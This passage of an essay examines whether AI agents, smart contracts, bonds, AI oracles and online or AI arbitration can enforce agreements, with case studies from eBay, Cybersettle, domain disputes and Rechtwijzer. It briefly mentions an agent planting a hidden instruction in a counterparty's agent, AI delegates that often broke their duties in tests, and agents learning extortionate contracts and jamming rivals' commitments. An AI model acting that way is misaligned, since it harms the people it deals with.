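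Kominers and Weyl show that such a system becomes fully efficient as the number of sellers grows, whereas bargaining with individual vetoes breaks down. However, some owners may have to sell at a loss, and the size of that loss depends on how well the shares reflect what the properties are worth to their owners. AI could estimate those values better and calculate the taxes instantly, but the owner who wanted $7,500 has no reason to sell unless someone has the authority to force the sale.

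Dixit and Olson also conclude that a kind of coercion can restore efficiency. If a council can charge each of the ten households $4.50 for the light, each gains $5.50. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, a laboratory study, is consistent with this. More people joined when the players set the minimum contribution themselves, but voluntary coalitions still produced less cooperation than forcing everyone to take part. The experiment does not test the main danger of compulsion, that the council may also charge households for a light they don't want.

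People sometimes accept compulsion in advance. Someone who buys a flat usually agrees to be bound by the majority of owners on repairs, and can buy elsewhere if that seems too risky. AI agents could make such rules easier to compare and cheaper to run. But if a street already has fifty independent owners, they can adopt a majority rule by contract only if all fifty agree, so any of them can hold out.

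## What a smart contract can and cannot enforce

Even if everyone signs, the penalty clauses that Coase relied on need a court to enforce them. Many proposals for AI bargaining instead use a smart contract, a program that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record of who owns what that many computers store and update together. These computers all run the same program, so neither party can block a payment by refusing to make it.

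### From deposit to payout

The laundry owner agrees to pay the factory owner $80 to filter the factory's smoke for a year. The factory owner can switch the filter off if paid in advance, and the laundry owner can refuse to pay if the money is due at the end of the year.

To avoid both problems, the owners agree on a program and publish it on a blockchain. In January the laundry owner sends the program $80, which neither owner can withdraw. Every day, a sensor in the chimney reports whether the smoke is clean. At the end of the year, the program sends the $80 to the factory owner if the sensor has reported at least 350 clean days. Otherwise it returns the money to the laundry owner. The owners have to trust the sensor but not each other.

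"Enforcement" can mean moving assets the parties have already locked up, punishing a breach afterwards, or making someone perform a physical act. A smart contract can automate only the first. The program can send the $80 to either owner, but it cannot fit the filter. If the factory smokes all year and ruins $100 worth of linen, the laundry owner gets the $80 back but nothing for the linen, because the program holds none of the factory owner's money. A court could order the factory owner to pay, and send bailiffs if necessary.

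Programs control some machines directly. One could keep a rental car from starting once the renter stops paying. But whoever has the car can rewire it, and the owner of a missile or a data centre has more skill and more reason to bypass such a control.

### How large a bond has to be

A program can punish a breach if the parties deposit the penalty in advance. This deposit is a bond. In the two-firm race, each firm would hand over its fine at the start and get it back for being careful. If *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *B* the bond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

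*p* × *B* ≥ *G*.

If a firm would gain $10 million by cheating and has a 50% chance of being found out, the bond must be at least $20 million. If the firm could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, locking it up costs $1.6 million a year, even if nobody cheats. The cost is lower if the deposit earns interest. Better monitoring that raises the chance of detection to 90% would cut the bond to about $11 million and the yearly cost to $0.9 million.

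Now suppose the prize is $1 trillion, which is not absurd for a race to build AI that can do most jobs. With a 50% chance of detection, each firm must lock up $2 trillion as a bond, at a cost of $160 billion a year. For comparison, the computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer puts the value of all bitcoin at $1.4 trillion (*Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, 2026). Even certain detection would only cut the bond to $1 trillion. And no bond deters a firm that expects winning to make it powerful enough to take the money back.

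Uncertainty about how much a cheat could gain makes this worse. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that penalties fall short when payoffs are "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous gains are rare but not negligible. It cites a 2023 incident in which someone exploited such a mismatch between penalty and payoff, causing a $20 million loss. A bond that deters cheating for the usual payoff can't solve this, because a cheat can wait for a much larger one.

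Rivals could sometimes split a long race into short stages. If a month of cheating gains a firm only $10 million and the others can then catch up, a $20 million bond may be enough for each month. It would not be enough if a single month could decide the race.

### Who tells the program what happened

The chimney sensor is an oracle, a source that supplies a smart contract with information about events outside its ledger. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains that the program can't look things up itself because every computer on the network must be able to repeat the calculation and get the same result, and a website may give different answers at different times. The program therefore has to accept what the oracle reports, so the factory owner could defeat the arrangement by putting the sensor in a plastic bag. Kota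 cites an estimate that attackers stole over $400 million in 2022 by manipulating oracles.

Bonds can also help settle questions that need judgement. On the betting site Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and backs it with a deposit. If nobody challenges it within a set period, from two hours to two days, the program accepts it. Kota reports that people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. Challenged proposals go to a vote among the holders of a digital token, who lose money if they vote against the final result.

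An AI system could read the evidence instead. Kota gave three AI models 1,189 questions that Kalshi, a regulated betting exchange, had already settled, and gave each model the same search results. Combining their independent answers gave the right result 83% of the time. Accuracy was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for companies and cryptocurrency. When the models debated each question, accuracy fell to about 76%, as confident models with the wrong answer persuaded models that had been right.

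The models all agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and were right on 98% of those. That implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. These were small or older models, and the best current ones would surely do better. But the models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them gave less protection against errors than it might seem.

Even rare mistakes by the oracle raise the cost of a bond. Suppose the oracle wrongly rules against an honest firm 2% of the time. The bond's deterrent effect depends on how much cheating increases a firm's chance of losing it. In the $10 million example, cheating now raises that chance by 48 percentage points, from 2% to 50%, so the bond must rise from $20 million to about $20.8 million. An honest firm then loses about $400,000 on average each time the oracle judges it.

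Even a system that read its sources perfectly would depend on those sources being accurate. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at the Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Polymarket users had bet on whether a missile would strike Israel that day, and an interception would have counted as "no". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Fabian received threats demanding a change to the article, one with a 90-minute deadline. CTech adds that someone sent Fabian a fabricated screenshot in which Fabian appeared to admit that the missile had been intercepted.

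An AI oracle can thus do the reading, but the parties can still dispute the evidence. This is progress where evidence is hard to fake, for instance when everything at issue happened on a computer network. Forethought suggests starting with such cases, because current AI systems cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. The larger the bond, the more someone would pay to fake the evidence. Destroying a forfeited bond, instead of giving it to the other side, removes one motive for framing an honest rival.

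### Cases that nobody foresaw

The contract between the two owners also fails if a strike closes the factory for a year, because the sensor correctly measures clean air and the program pays the factory owner $80 for a filter that nobody fitted. The owners could add a clause about strikes, but if a wildfire filled the street with smoke, the factory owner would lose the $80 despite running the filter every day. Nobody can list every case in advance, so economists call such contracts incomplete. A court can consider what the owners meant, and two reasonable owners can agree to overlook the wildfire, but the program still does what its code requires.

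A smart contract's rigidity could be dangerous in an agreement between AI developers. The contract might confiscate a firm's bond for training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, but a new technique might produce an equally dangerous model with less. The contract would return the bond of a firm that used this technique, and confiscate the bond of a firm that slightly exceeded the limit to fix a safety fault.

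Simple words can cause the same trouble. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. People traded over $200 million on it. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which only some people considered a suit. The token holders decided on "no", and traders who had bet on "yes" complained that a few large holders controlled the vote.

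Wen and colleagues asked AI models to settle 259 disputed questions using only evidence from before the final decision. The best model matched the official result 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the token holders, so it doesn't show whether a model would be right in a case like the suit, where the complaint is that the token holders were wrong.

The same study's results are less encouraging about preventing disputes. Forethought proposes using AI to suggest clearer terms before anyone signs. But when Wen and colleagues showed models only the rules of a question and asked whether a dispute would follow, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may find more loopholes, but Wen and colleagues think disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports, which models can't learn about from the rules.

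The parties can instead appoint an arbitrator to fill the gaps, or let someone pause or amend the program. Either way, they give up some of the automatic enforcement that made a program attractive, because anyone with the power to correct unfair results could also use it to excuse a cheater from a result that was fair.

### Who decided in the case of The DAO

Even without such a clause, people can sometimes override a smart contract. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts. Investors contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to use it. In May 2016 Sirer and two colleagues published a warning about flaws in the fund's design, and three weeks later someone exploited one of them.

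Sirer compares the flaw in The DAO's code to a cash machine that hands over money before updating the balance. The attacker kept making withdrawals before the program recorded the previous one, and took about $60 million. These withdrawals were valid under the code's rules. The attacker controlled 5% of all ether, though The DAO's waiting periods kept them from moving it out quickly.

Ethereum's users argued for weeks about whether to reverse the theft. The Ethereum developer Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that no single organisation could make it. On 20 July the network adopted new software that changed the ledger. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether into a program from which investors could reclaim their money. Roughly 85% of miners, the operators who at the time added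 new entries to the ledger, switched to the new version.

The Ethereum Foundation backed this version too, citing a vote of ether holders and the version's adoption by other services (Buterin 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*). Those who objected continued the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, which Sirer says is worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum.

So the people who ran, used and maintained the network made the final decision, and many of them owned ether and had a direct interest in the result. They probably reached the fairer outcome. But rivals could not rely on the code alone to enforce an agreement if a large enough loss would lead the network to change the record. A government that had just forfeited a huge bond would have a strong reason to press for such a change.

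Recent events suggest that whether a blockchain's operators can reverse transactions depends on the network, and one case from Ethereum's early years might be a poor guide to networks today. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) describes how the operators of Cronos, a smaller blockchain, responded to an attack in August 2026 by erasing nearly two hours of history, including every unrelated transaction. This recovered $111 million, but not the $9 million that the attacker had already moved to other blockchains. Daodu thinks that the thousands of independent operators behind Bitcoin and Ethereum would now find it practically impossible to coordinate such a reversal.

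Thieves stole $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the companies that issue two digital dollars froze $1.8 billion of it within 40 minutes, but the thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. If rivals post their bonds in digital dollars, a private company and the government that regulates it can likewise intervene, whereas probably nobody can correct a mistake if the bonds are in ether.

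The power to override a program can also be cheap to buy. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone bought $20,200 worth of voting tokens on a declining blockchain and used them to take control of programs holding $9.5 million.

### What the law says about contracts made by software

Courts can also correct a bad result. A judge may be unable to stop a smart contract from paying, but can order the recipient to return the money if the recipient is within the court's reach.

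The law on such contracts is still developing. In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting that covers AI and smart contracts (UN Information Service, 2024). It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, a court may not reject a contract solely because its terms are in computer code, because no human reviewed it, or because it relies on a changing source of data, such as an oracle. A court may still reject a contract on other grounds, including fraud and illegality.

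Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. If a laundry owner's AI agent agrees to pay $800 instead of $80, the owner would normally be bound. An optional article makes an exception if the owner could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. That would protect the owner if a factory's agent had planted a hidden instruction, but might not if an honest counterparty thought $800 was a generous offer.

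Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect legislation to take time. Their working draft of May 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offers terms that businesses can adopt in the meantime. They found no common understanding of an "unexpected outcome" and propose three definitions. One depends on whether the agent departed from its user's settings, and another on whether the parties could reasonably have expected the action. The AI delegates in Liu's tests broke their duties so often that a business using one might struggle to call a breach unexpected under the latter definition.

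Existing law may already bind companies to deals their agents were not supposed to make. Forkast reports that the American Arbitration Association has warned of this, partly because a company can ratify an unauthorised deal after the fact. For ordinary business, legislators can settle who bears the loss, but that does not give courts any more power over a state that refuses to pay.

### Other ways for AI systems to bind themselves

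A smart contract is one of several devices that could make an AI system's promises credible. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the main ones in a world with several powerful AI systems and no authority above them.

| Approach | Why others might believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each system can inspect how the other makes decisions | Systems built like today's are opaque, and one could have arranged a way to cheat before the inspection |
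| Shared verifier | A much more capable system judges whether each side means what it promises | It is expensive, and must improve as fast as the systems it judges |
| Networks of trust | A trusts B and B trusts C, so B can vouch for A and C to each other | The right links may not exist |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism acts without further decisions | It is rigid and cannot express most complex deals |
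| Delegation | A principal appoints an agent with different goals, such as a manager paid to keep the firm in a market whatever the cost | Others must be able to check the agent's goals |
| Reputation and punishment | Breaking a promise spoils future deals | A party may cheat when the stakes are high enough to end the game |

Smart contracts are best classed as automatic commitment devices. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system that sensors alone could apparently trigger, allowing nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. Such rigidity is dangerous because unusual weather has caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems. The Soviet Union also told few outsiders about the system, which undermined its purpose, because a commitment deters only those who know about it.

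The weakness of reputation is especially relevant to Krier's hope that trust earned in parking disputes will carry over to disputes between states. A system that planned to cheat only when it could win everything would also behave well in parking disputes, so its good record there would be little evidence of what it would do in the last round of a race.

Leskelä concludes that every approach has serious drawbacks, but that systems might combine them. For example, a shared verifier could serve as the oracle for a bond. It would be harder to fool than the chimney sensor it replaced, but everyone would have to depend on it.

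### Binding threats

A firm in the two-firm race can safely commit to being careful only if the commitment is conditional on its rival being careful too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says more generally that conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can overcome a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that conditional commitments can support threats as well as promises.

Firm A could also deposit a large bond that it forfeits if it ever accepts a deal in which B pays it less than 1.9. B then pays, because paying leaves it with 1.1 and refusing leaves it with 1 when both race. A ends up with 4.9. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents learned to propose contracts of this kind, leaving the others almost nothing. They expect agents to compete to commit first, for instance by jamming the network so that a rival's commitment does not arrive. If both firms post such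 bonds at the same moment, no deal lets both keep their bonds, and they end up racing even though both wanted an agreement.

A threat to do damage may need only a small bond, because the size of the bond depends on what the threat costs to carry out, not on the harm it would do. The factory owner might demand $90 from the laundry owner and threaten otherwise to burn dirtier fuel, which costs the factory an extra $10 and ruins another $100 worth of linen. Without a commitment, the laundry owner can ignore the threat, because burning the fuel would only lose the factory money. A bond of $11 that the factory owner forfeits by backing down makes the threat credible.

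Leskelä is more hopeful about most other forms of commitment. Verifying a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat doesn't want to help prove that the threat is real. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which work well for destructive threats but badly for complex trades. A short program that anyone can read on a public ledger is close to such a mechanism.

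The laundry owner could respond by posting their own bond, which they forfeit if they ever pay an extortionist. This deters the factory owner only if they see the bond before making the threat, so it gives both sides another reason to commit early. Leskelä would prefer a shared verifier that refuses to certify extortion. Somebody would then have to define extortion in a way that distinguishes it from legitimate threats, such as "fit a filter or I will take you to court".

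## Online dispute resolution and negotiation software since the 1990s

Since the late 1990s, companies and governments have experimented with online dispute resolution, which uses software to settle disputes with or without a human decision-maker. Their results are some of the best evidence on whether a cheaper procedure leads people to reach agreements and keep them. One system grew to handle millions of disputes a year, while another closed because hardly anyone could get the other side to take part.

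### Sixty million disputes a year

In about March 1999, eBay linked its website to an experimental dispute service founded by Ethan Katsh. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, Katsh recalls that the service received about 200 disputes in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. He adds that those 200 probably took more human effort than the 60 million a year that came later.

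People who write about online dispute resolution often repeat the claim that systems built at eBay and its payment company, PayPal, handled more than 60 million disputes a year. The figure comes from Colin Rule, who directed the work there from 2003 to 2011 and published the number soon after leaving. It is an insider's round number from about 2011, and it counts disputes handled, not disputes settled. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*, an article about Rule, adds that 90% of them needed no human. That isn't a settlement rate either, because it can include buyers who gave up.

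Most of these disputes were about purchases of $70–100 that had not arrived or did not match the description. The software asked what had gone wrong and let the buyer and seller exchange messages. If they could not agree, eBay or PayPal decided. PayPal had usually processed the payment and could hold or reverse it, so a seller gained nothing by ignoring a complaint. eBay also had a commercial reason to run the service, since buyers who expect a refund when things go wrong buy more. By the time Rule wrote *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, eBay was selling over $80 billion of goods a year.

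### Settling on secret numbers

Cybersettle, a service for insurers and injury lawyers, replaced haggling with a formula. As Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles 125 million dispute* explains, the insurer entered three secret offers and the claimant's lawyer entered three secret demands, one for each of three rounds. Under Cybersettle's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, the program compares the two figures in each round and permanently deletes any pair that does not produce a settlement. *Cybersettle Inc v. National Arbitration Forum* (2006), a court ruling on that patent, quotes an example in which a claim settles halfway between the two figures once the offer is within 20% of the demand. With invented numbers, it works like this:

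| Round | Insurer's offer | Claimant's demand | Lowest offer that would settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 | No deal |
| 2 | $48,000 | $68,000 | $54,400 | No deal |
| 3 | $55,000 | $62,000 | $49,600 | Deal at $58,500 |

Neither side has to look weak by moving first, and a failed offer can't come back to hurt the insurer in court.

The insurer in this example pays $3,500 more than it offered. Because the midpoint can be up to 12.5% above the offer, an insurer that couldn't pay more than $55,000 would enter about $48,900. The claimant would raise the demand for the same reason. If both adjust just enough to stay within their limits, the claim settles exactly when the insurer's limit is at least as high as the claimant's. But each can gain by adjusting a little more, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem returns and some claims go unsettled even though settling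 would benefit both sides.

Cybersettle held no money and had no power over either side. It needed little of either, because the claimant could sue and the insurer was paying lawyers for as long as the case stayed open. A settlement was an ordinary contract that a court would enforce, and the insurer could afford to pay it.

### Trading across several issues

Smartsettle, a family of negotiation programs, includes a blind-bidding tool for disputes about a single number and a more complex tool for disputes with many issues. With the latter, each side privately tells the program how much it cares about each issue, and the program searches for trades.

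Suppose a builder and a client disagree about a finishing date, a sum of money and a warranty. Each divides 100 points among the three issues according to how much it values getting its way on each.

| | Client | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing date | 60 | 20 |
| Money | 30 | 50 |
| Warranty | 10 | 30 |

Splitting every issue evenly gives each side 50 points. If the client instead gets the early finish and a quarter of the money, and the builder gets the rest of the money and gives no warranty, each side gets 67.5 points.

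But the client can do better by lying. If the client claims that the date is worth 40 points and the money 50, a program designed to give both sides equal scores will award the client 40% of the money. The client's true score is then 72 points, and the builder's is 60. Yang and Nyarko's AI mediator, which proposed improvements to deals that people had already made, reduced the incentive to lie by leaving the price mostly unchanged.

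Like Cybersettle, Smartsettle relies on the parties wanting a settlement. It can show them a better contract, but if one party breaks it, the other has to go to court.

### Taking away a domain name

In 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, approved a policy for disputes over web addresses that contain a company's trademark. People accept the policy as part of the contract when they register an address, according to the text in ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026), so they have consented to the procedure before any dispute begins. Someone who registers such an address, perhaps to send fake job offers, can therefore lose it without agreeing to a settlement.

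Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, set out the steps. The trademark owner files a complaint with one of five approved providers and must show that

- the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark,
- its holder has no legitimate interest in it, and
- the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

The process works without the holder's cooperation. The registrar, the company through which the holder registered the name, locks the name so that the holder can't move it elsewhere. The holder has 20 days to respond, and a panel of one or three people then has 14 days to decide. If the trademark owner wins, ICANN requires the registrar to carry out the decision after waiting ten business days. The wait gives the holder a chance to go to court.

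The largest provider, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and the second-largest provider, Forum, together decided 8,236 cases that year. GigaLaw (2026) counted over 11% more decisions in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

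Trademark owners nearly always win. Panels ordered a transfer in 93.3% of decisions in the third quarter of 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025). Adjibi and colleagues, who analysed 90,153 decisions going back to 1999, point out that ICANN designed the policy for the most flagrant cases. Their data also show that the result depends heavily on whether the domain holder responds. Complainants won over 95% of single-panellist cases at most providers when the holder did not respond, and fewer than half of cases when the holder responded and three panellists decided. Trademark owners also choose the provider, which raises a separate question about neutrality.

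The procedure is cheap by legal standards. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a complaint cost $1,720 on average without a lawyer and $4,592 with one, while a trademark opposition case cost $168,000. But it seldom produces an agreement. About 85% of all disputes filed by August 2024 had ended in a published decision, and the rest were withdrawals, settlements or pending cases.

Panel decisions can be enforced because registrars control the disputed domain names, but registrars don't always act promptly. They took 28 business days on average to carry out a decision, and holders kept more than 2,700 malicious names for up to four months after a panel had ordered a transfer.

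### An online tribunal with a statute behind it

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, decides claims of up to $5,000, disputes between apartment owners, some disputes about vehicle accidents, and a few other kinds of case. A free online tool first explains the law and offers template letters. People who file a claim can negotiate online, then with the help of a human case manager. If they don't settle, a tribunal member makes a binding decision.

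The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* counts 35,146 uses of the free tool, a quarter of which led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves, though some probably gave up. It received 8,806 claims that year and closed 6,928. Of the closed claims, 54% ended by consent or withdrawal, 23% in a final decision, and 16% because a party did not respond or broke the rules.

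The 54% is easily mistaken for a settlement rate, but more recent monthly figures from the Civil Resolution Tribunal list withdrawals and settlements separately. In one month in mid-2026, the tribunal closed 548 small claims. Applicants withdrew 232, the parties resolved 22 by agreement, 190 ended in decisions for default or non-compliance, and 104 ended in final decisions. Some people withdraw a claim after settling it privately, so the settlement rate for that month could be between 4% and 46%.

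The 190 cases show that, under the statute, a respondent can't stop a claim by ignoring it, because the tribunal can assume that they are liable and decide without them. A winner who still isn't paid can file the tribunal's order with the court and then try to have the loser's wages garnished or goods seized, according to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Enforcing small claims orders*. The People's Law School's *How to enforce Civil Resolution Tribunal award* warns winners that they may face "more paperwork, delay and anxiety". RNZ (2025) reports a case from New Zealand's tribunals in which a bailiff could take nothing from a company because, on paper, it had no assets.

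The tribunal has also become slower as more people use it. New claims rose by 66% in three years, staffing did not keep pace, and the average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days in 2022/23 to 277 in 2024/25. AI could plausibly help a lot, since the tribunal is short of people to read files and write decisions.

### Rechtwijzer

After leaving eBay, Rule co-founded Modria, which sold software for online dispute resolution. The Dutch legal aid board and HiiL, a non-profit in The Hague, used the software to build a divorce service called Rechtwijzer Uit Elkaar. One partner answered questions about the separation and invited the other to do the same. The couple then worked through arrangements for children, housing, money and maintenance while the service gave them information about the legal rules, and a neutral lawyer reviewed the result. Couples could also pay a fixed fee for mediation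 or a decision.

HiiL's *Rechtwijzer*, an account of why the project ended, reports that over 70% of participants rated the Rechtwijzer process as fair to a great or very great extent. But few couples used it. Legal Futures' *Pioneering ODR platform to rein in ambitions after commercial setback* puts the number at around 700 divorces a year, out of about 35,000 in the Netherlands. The partners ended their cooperation in March 2017. HiiL's *Case study One Stop Shop Uitelkaar* (2022) says that the business model was not financially viable, and that one of the founders turned the service into a private company, which launched a successor.

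HiiL's staff disagreed about the underlying cause. Some blamed the "submission problem", the difficulty of getting both people in a conflict to accept the same procedure. They wanted strong incentives to take part, such as a court's power to decide by default. Others thought an easy and attractive service would be enough. HiiL also blamed legal aid boards, which spent 80–95% of their budgets on lawyers, and noted that neither the board nor the justice ministry had actively marketed the platform. In a lecture quoted in the New Law Journal, a judge offered another explanation, that people preferred courts.

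Rechtwijzer had a larger problem than the submission problem, which was that too few people started a case to cover its costs. In close to 60% of the cases that one partner started, the other joined, the couple finished their agreement and they registered the separation, a high rate for a voluntary service. Rechtwijzer's share of divorces rose from 2–3% to 5% after media coverage, which suggests that many couples had never heard of it.

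### The European Union's platform

The European Union's platform for complaints about online purchases let consumers file a complaint and ask the trader to accept an approved dispute-resolution body. The law required online traders to link to the platform from their websites, and two to three million people visited it every year. But traders were generally free to ignore the requests.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which closed the European Union's online dispute resolution platform, reports that only 2% of complaints received a positive reply from traders. That left about 200 cases a year across the EU, which implies roughly 10,000 complaints. The platform may have helped more people than this suggests, because some traders may have settled directly with customers after receiving a complaint. Still, most respondents to an official consultation wanted the EU to improve the platform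 substantially or close it. The EU concluded that so few cases did not justify the expense. The platform stopped accepting complaints in March 2025 and closed that July.

### Does control of the asset explain the difference?

A common explanation is that online dispute resolution works where the operator already holds the money, the account or the domain name, or where a statute compels people to use it. This explanation combines the problem of getting the other side to respond with the separate problem of making the loser comply.

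| System | What happened if the other side ignored it | Who could make the loser comply |
|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | The company could decide anyway | PayPal, by reversing the payment |
| Domain names | The panel decided anyway | The registrar |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The tribunal decided anyway | A court, if the loser had assets |
| Cybersettle | The lawsuit continued | A court |
| Rechtwijzer | The partner had to find another route to divorce | A court |
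| EU platform | The case went no further | Usually nobody, as there was no decision |

eBay, domain names and the EU platform fit the explanation well. The EU platform also shows that a statute has to compel the right thing, since traders had to advertise the service but not to use it. The tribunal fits only in part, because its statute guarantees a decision but not payment.

Cybersettle and Rechtwijzer held nothing of value and could not force anyone to take part, yet insurers used Cybersettle and most of the invited partners joined Rechtwijzer. In both cases, people who refused still faced a lawsuit or a divorce. People therefore seem to take part when refusing would leave them worse off, which can happen because the operator holds the money or because a court case is approaching.

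This comparison covers only a few systems, which also differ in other ways. A refund for an $80 purchase is much easier to settle than a divorce, and eBay could fund its service from its sales. The low cost of automation also mattered. SquareTrade, an early online service, charged $15 for a human mediator, and at that price, mediating 60 million disputes a year would cost $900 million. Control over payments gave sellers a reason to respond, but eBay could not have afforded to handle so many disputes without automation.

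### Parties who share no platform

Suppose a buyer has an $80 complaint and a 50% chance of winning if it is heard. If only 2% of sellers agree to a hearing, filing the complaint is worth 80 cents on average, so even a $1 fee is too much. An AI tool that eliminated the fee would make filing barely worthwhile. Filing would be worth $40, fifty times as much, if every seller agreed to a hearing or if the operator could decide the case and refund the buyer without the seller.

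AI tools could raise the response rate somewhat. A well-written message that proposes a fair settlement probably gets more replies than a form, and an AI delegate can answer when a busy trader wouldn't bother. But a trader who expects to lose has no reason to let the delegate accept.

Getting consent before a dispute is more promising because neither side yet knows who will want to refuse. Domain name registrants consent when they sign up, and in Forethought's design the parties name an AI arbitrator in their contract. This works for a builder and a client, but not for a laundry and a factory that have never signed anything with each other. Nor does it work for Krier's family and a passing truck, unless whoever controls the road makes paying the fee a condition of using it.

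When the parties have no shared platform or earlier contract, AI mediators probably have the best prospects in disputes already headed to court, where both sides are paying lawyers and neither can make the case go away by ignoring it. A company invited by a rival to discuss a shared limit on research can, like the European trader, simply leave the message unanswered.

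## AI arbitrators: how they decide and whether their awards bind

People who agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's award can't avoid a claim by ignoring it. But arbitration often costs more than a small dispute is worth. Suppose a tiler has a 70% chance of winning a $5,000 claim against a homeowner for finished work, which makes the claim worth $3,500 on average. If arbitration costs the tiler $4,000 whatever the result, bringing the claim loses $500 on average, compared with an average gain of $3,400 if arbitration costs $100.

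The homeowner can make the same calculation. If the procedure costs $4,000, they can refuse to pay and expect to hear no more about it, but if it costs $100, they would do well to offer close to $3,500 straight away.

Low prices also help people with bad claims. A $5,000 claim with a 3% chance of success is worth $150, so it too is worth bringing for $100, and the homeowner then has to spend time answering it. A very cheap service would probably need a penalty for hopeless claims.

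Price is only part of the problem. An AI arbitrator that usually applies the law correctly might still give different answers to the same close case. Even a correct award is of little use to the tiler if a court refuses to enforce it.

### From submissions to award

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It covers two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025), and both sides must opt in.

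The two sides submit their claims and evidence, and the AI summarises them. If it wrongly records the tiler's claim as $500, the tiler can correct the summary before the mistake affects the result. The AI then analyses the case and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator checks the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, the association trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases and refined it with human input.

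In the association's early tests, cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer 2026) was still citing similar estimates in May 2026. These estimates don't measure whether the awards were right. Even a 35% saving would matter to the tiler, cutting the price of a $4,000 procedure to $2,600 and turning an average loss of $500 into an average gain of $900. A $1,000 claim with the same chance of success would still be far too small to be worth bringing.

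The association planned to extend the service in 2026. Its competitor JAMS has been more cautious, offering AI transcription and guidelines for cases about AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

Forethought's design goes much further, since the AI decides the case itself and people see it only on a paid human appeal or when an auditor samples it. The AI would model several viewpoints, including legal precedent and common-sense morality, simulate a debate between them and choose the fairest result. This might produce kinder decisions than applying the law alone, but they would be harder to predict. Debate also made Kota's AI oracles less accurate.

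Forethought suggests testing such a system by running it alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human arbitrator's award binding the parties. This seems the best way to find out how well it handles real disputes, since most of the evidence so far comes from experiments with invented or simplified cases.

### Do AI judges follow the law?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied the defendant's likeability, which was not supposed to matter legally, by describing a remorseful defendant in some versions and a defiant one in others. They also varied whether a legally relevant earlier decision by the same tribunal supported the conviction.

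When the earlier decision supported the conviction, the judges upheld it 100% of the time for the defiant defendant but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. Only about eight judges saw each version of the case, so their percentages are rough. Law students in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car accident. An injured passenger would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages at the time of the original experiment. The accident happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to apply the law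 of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
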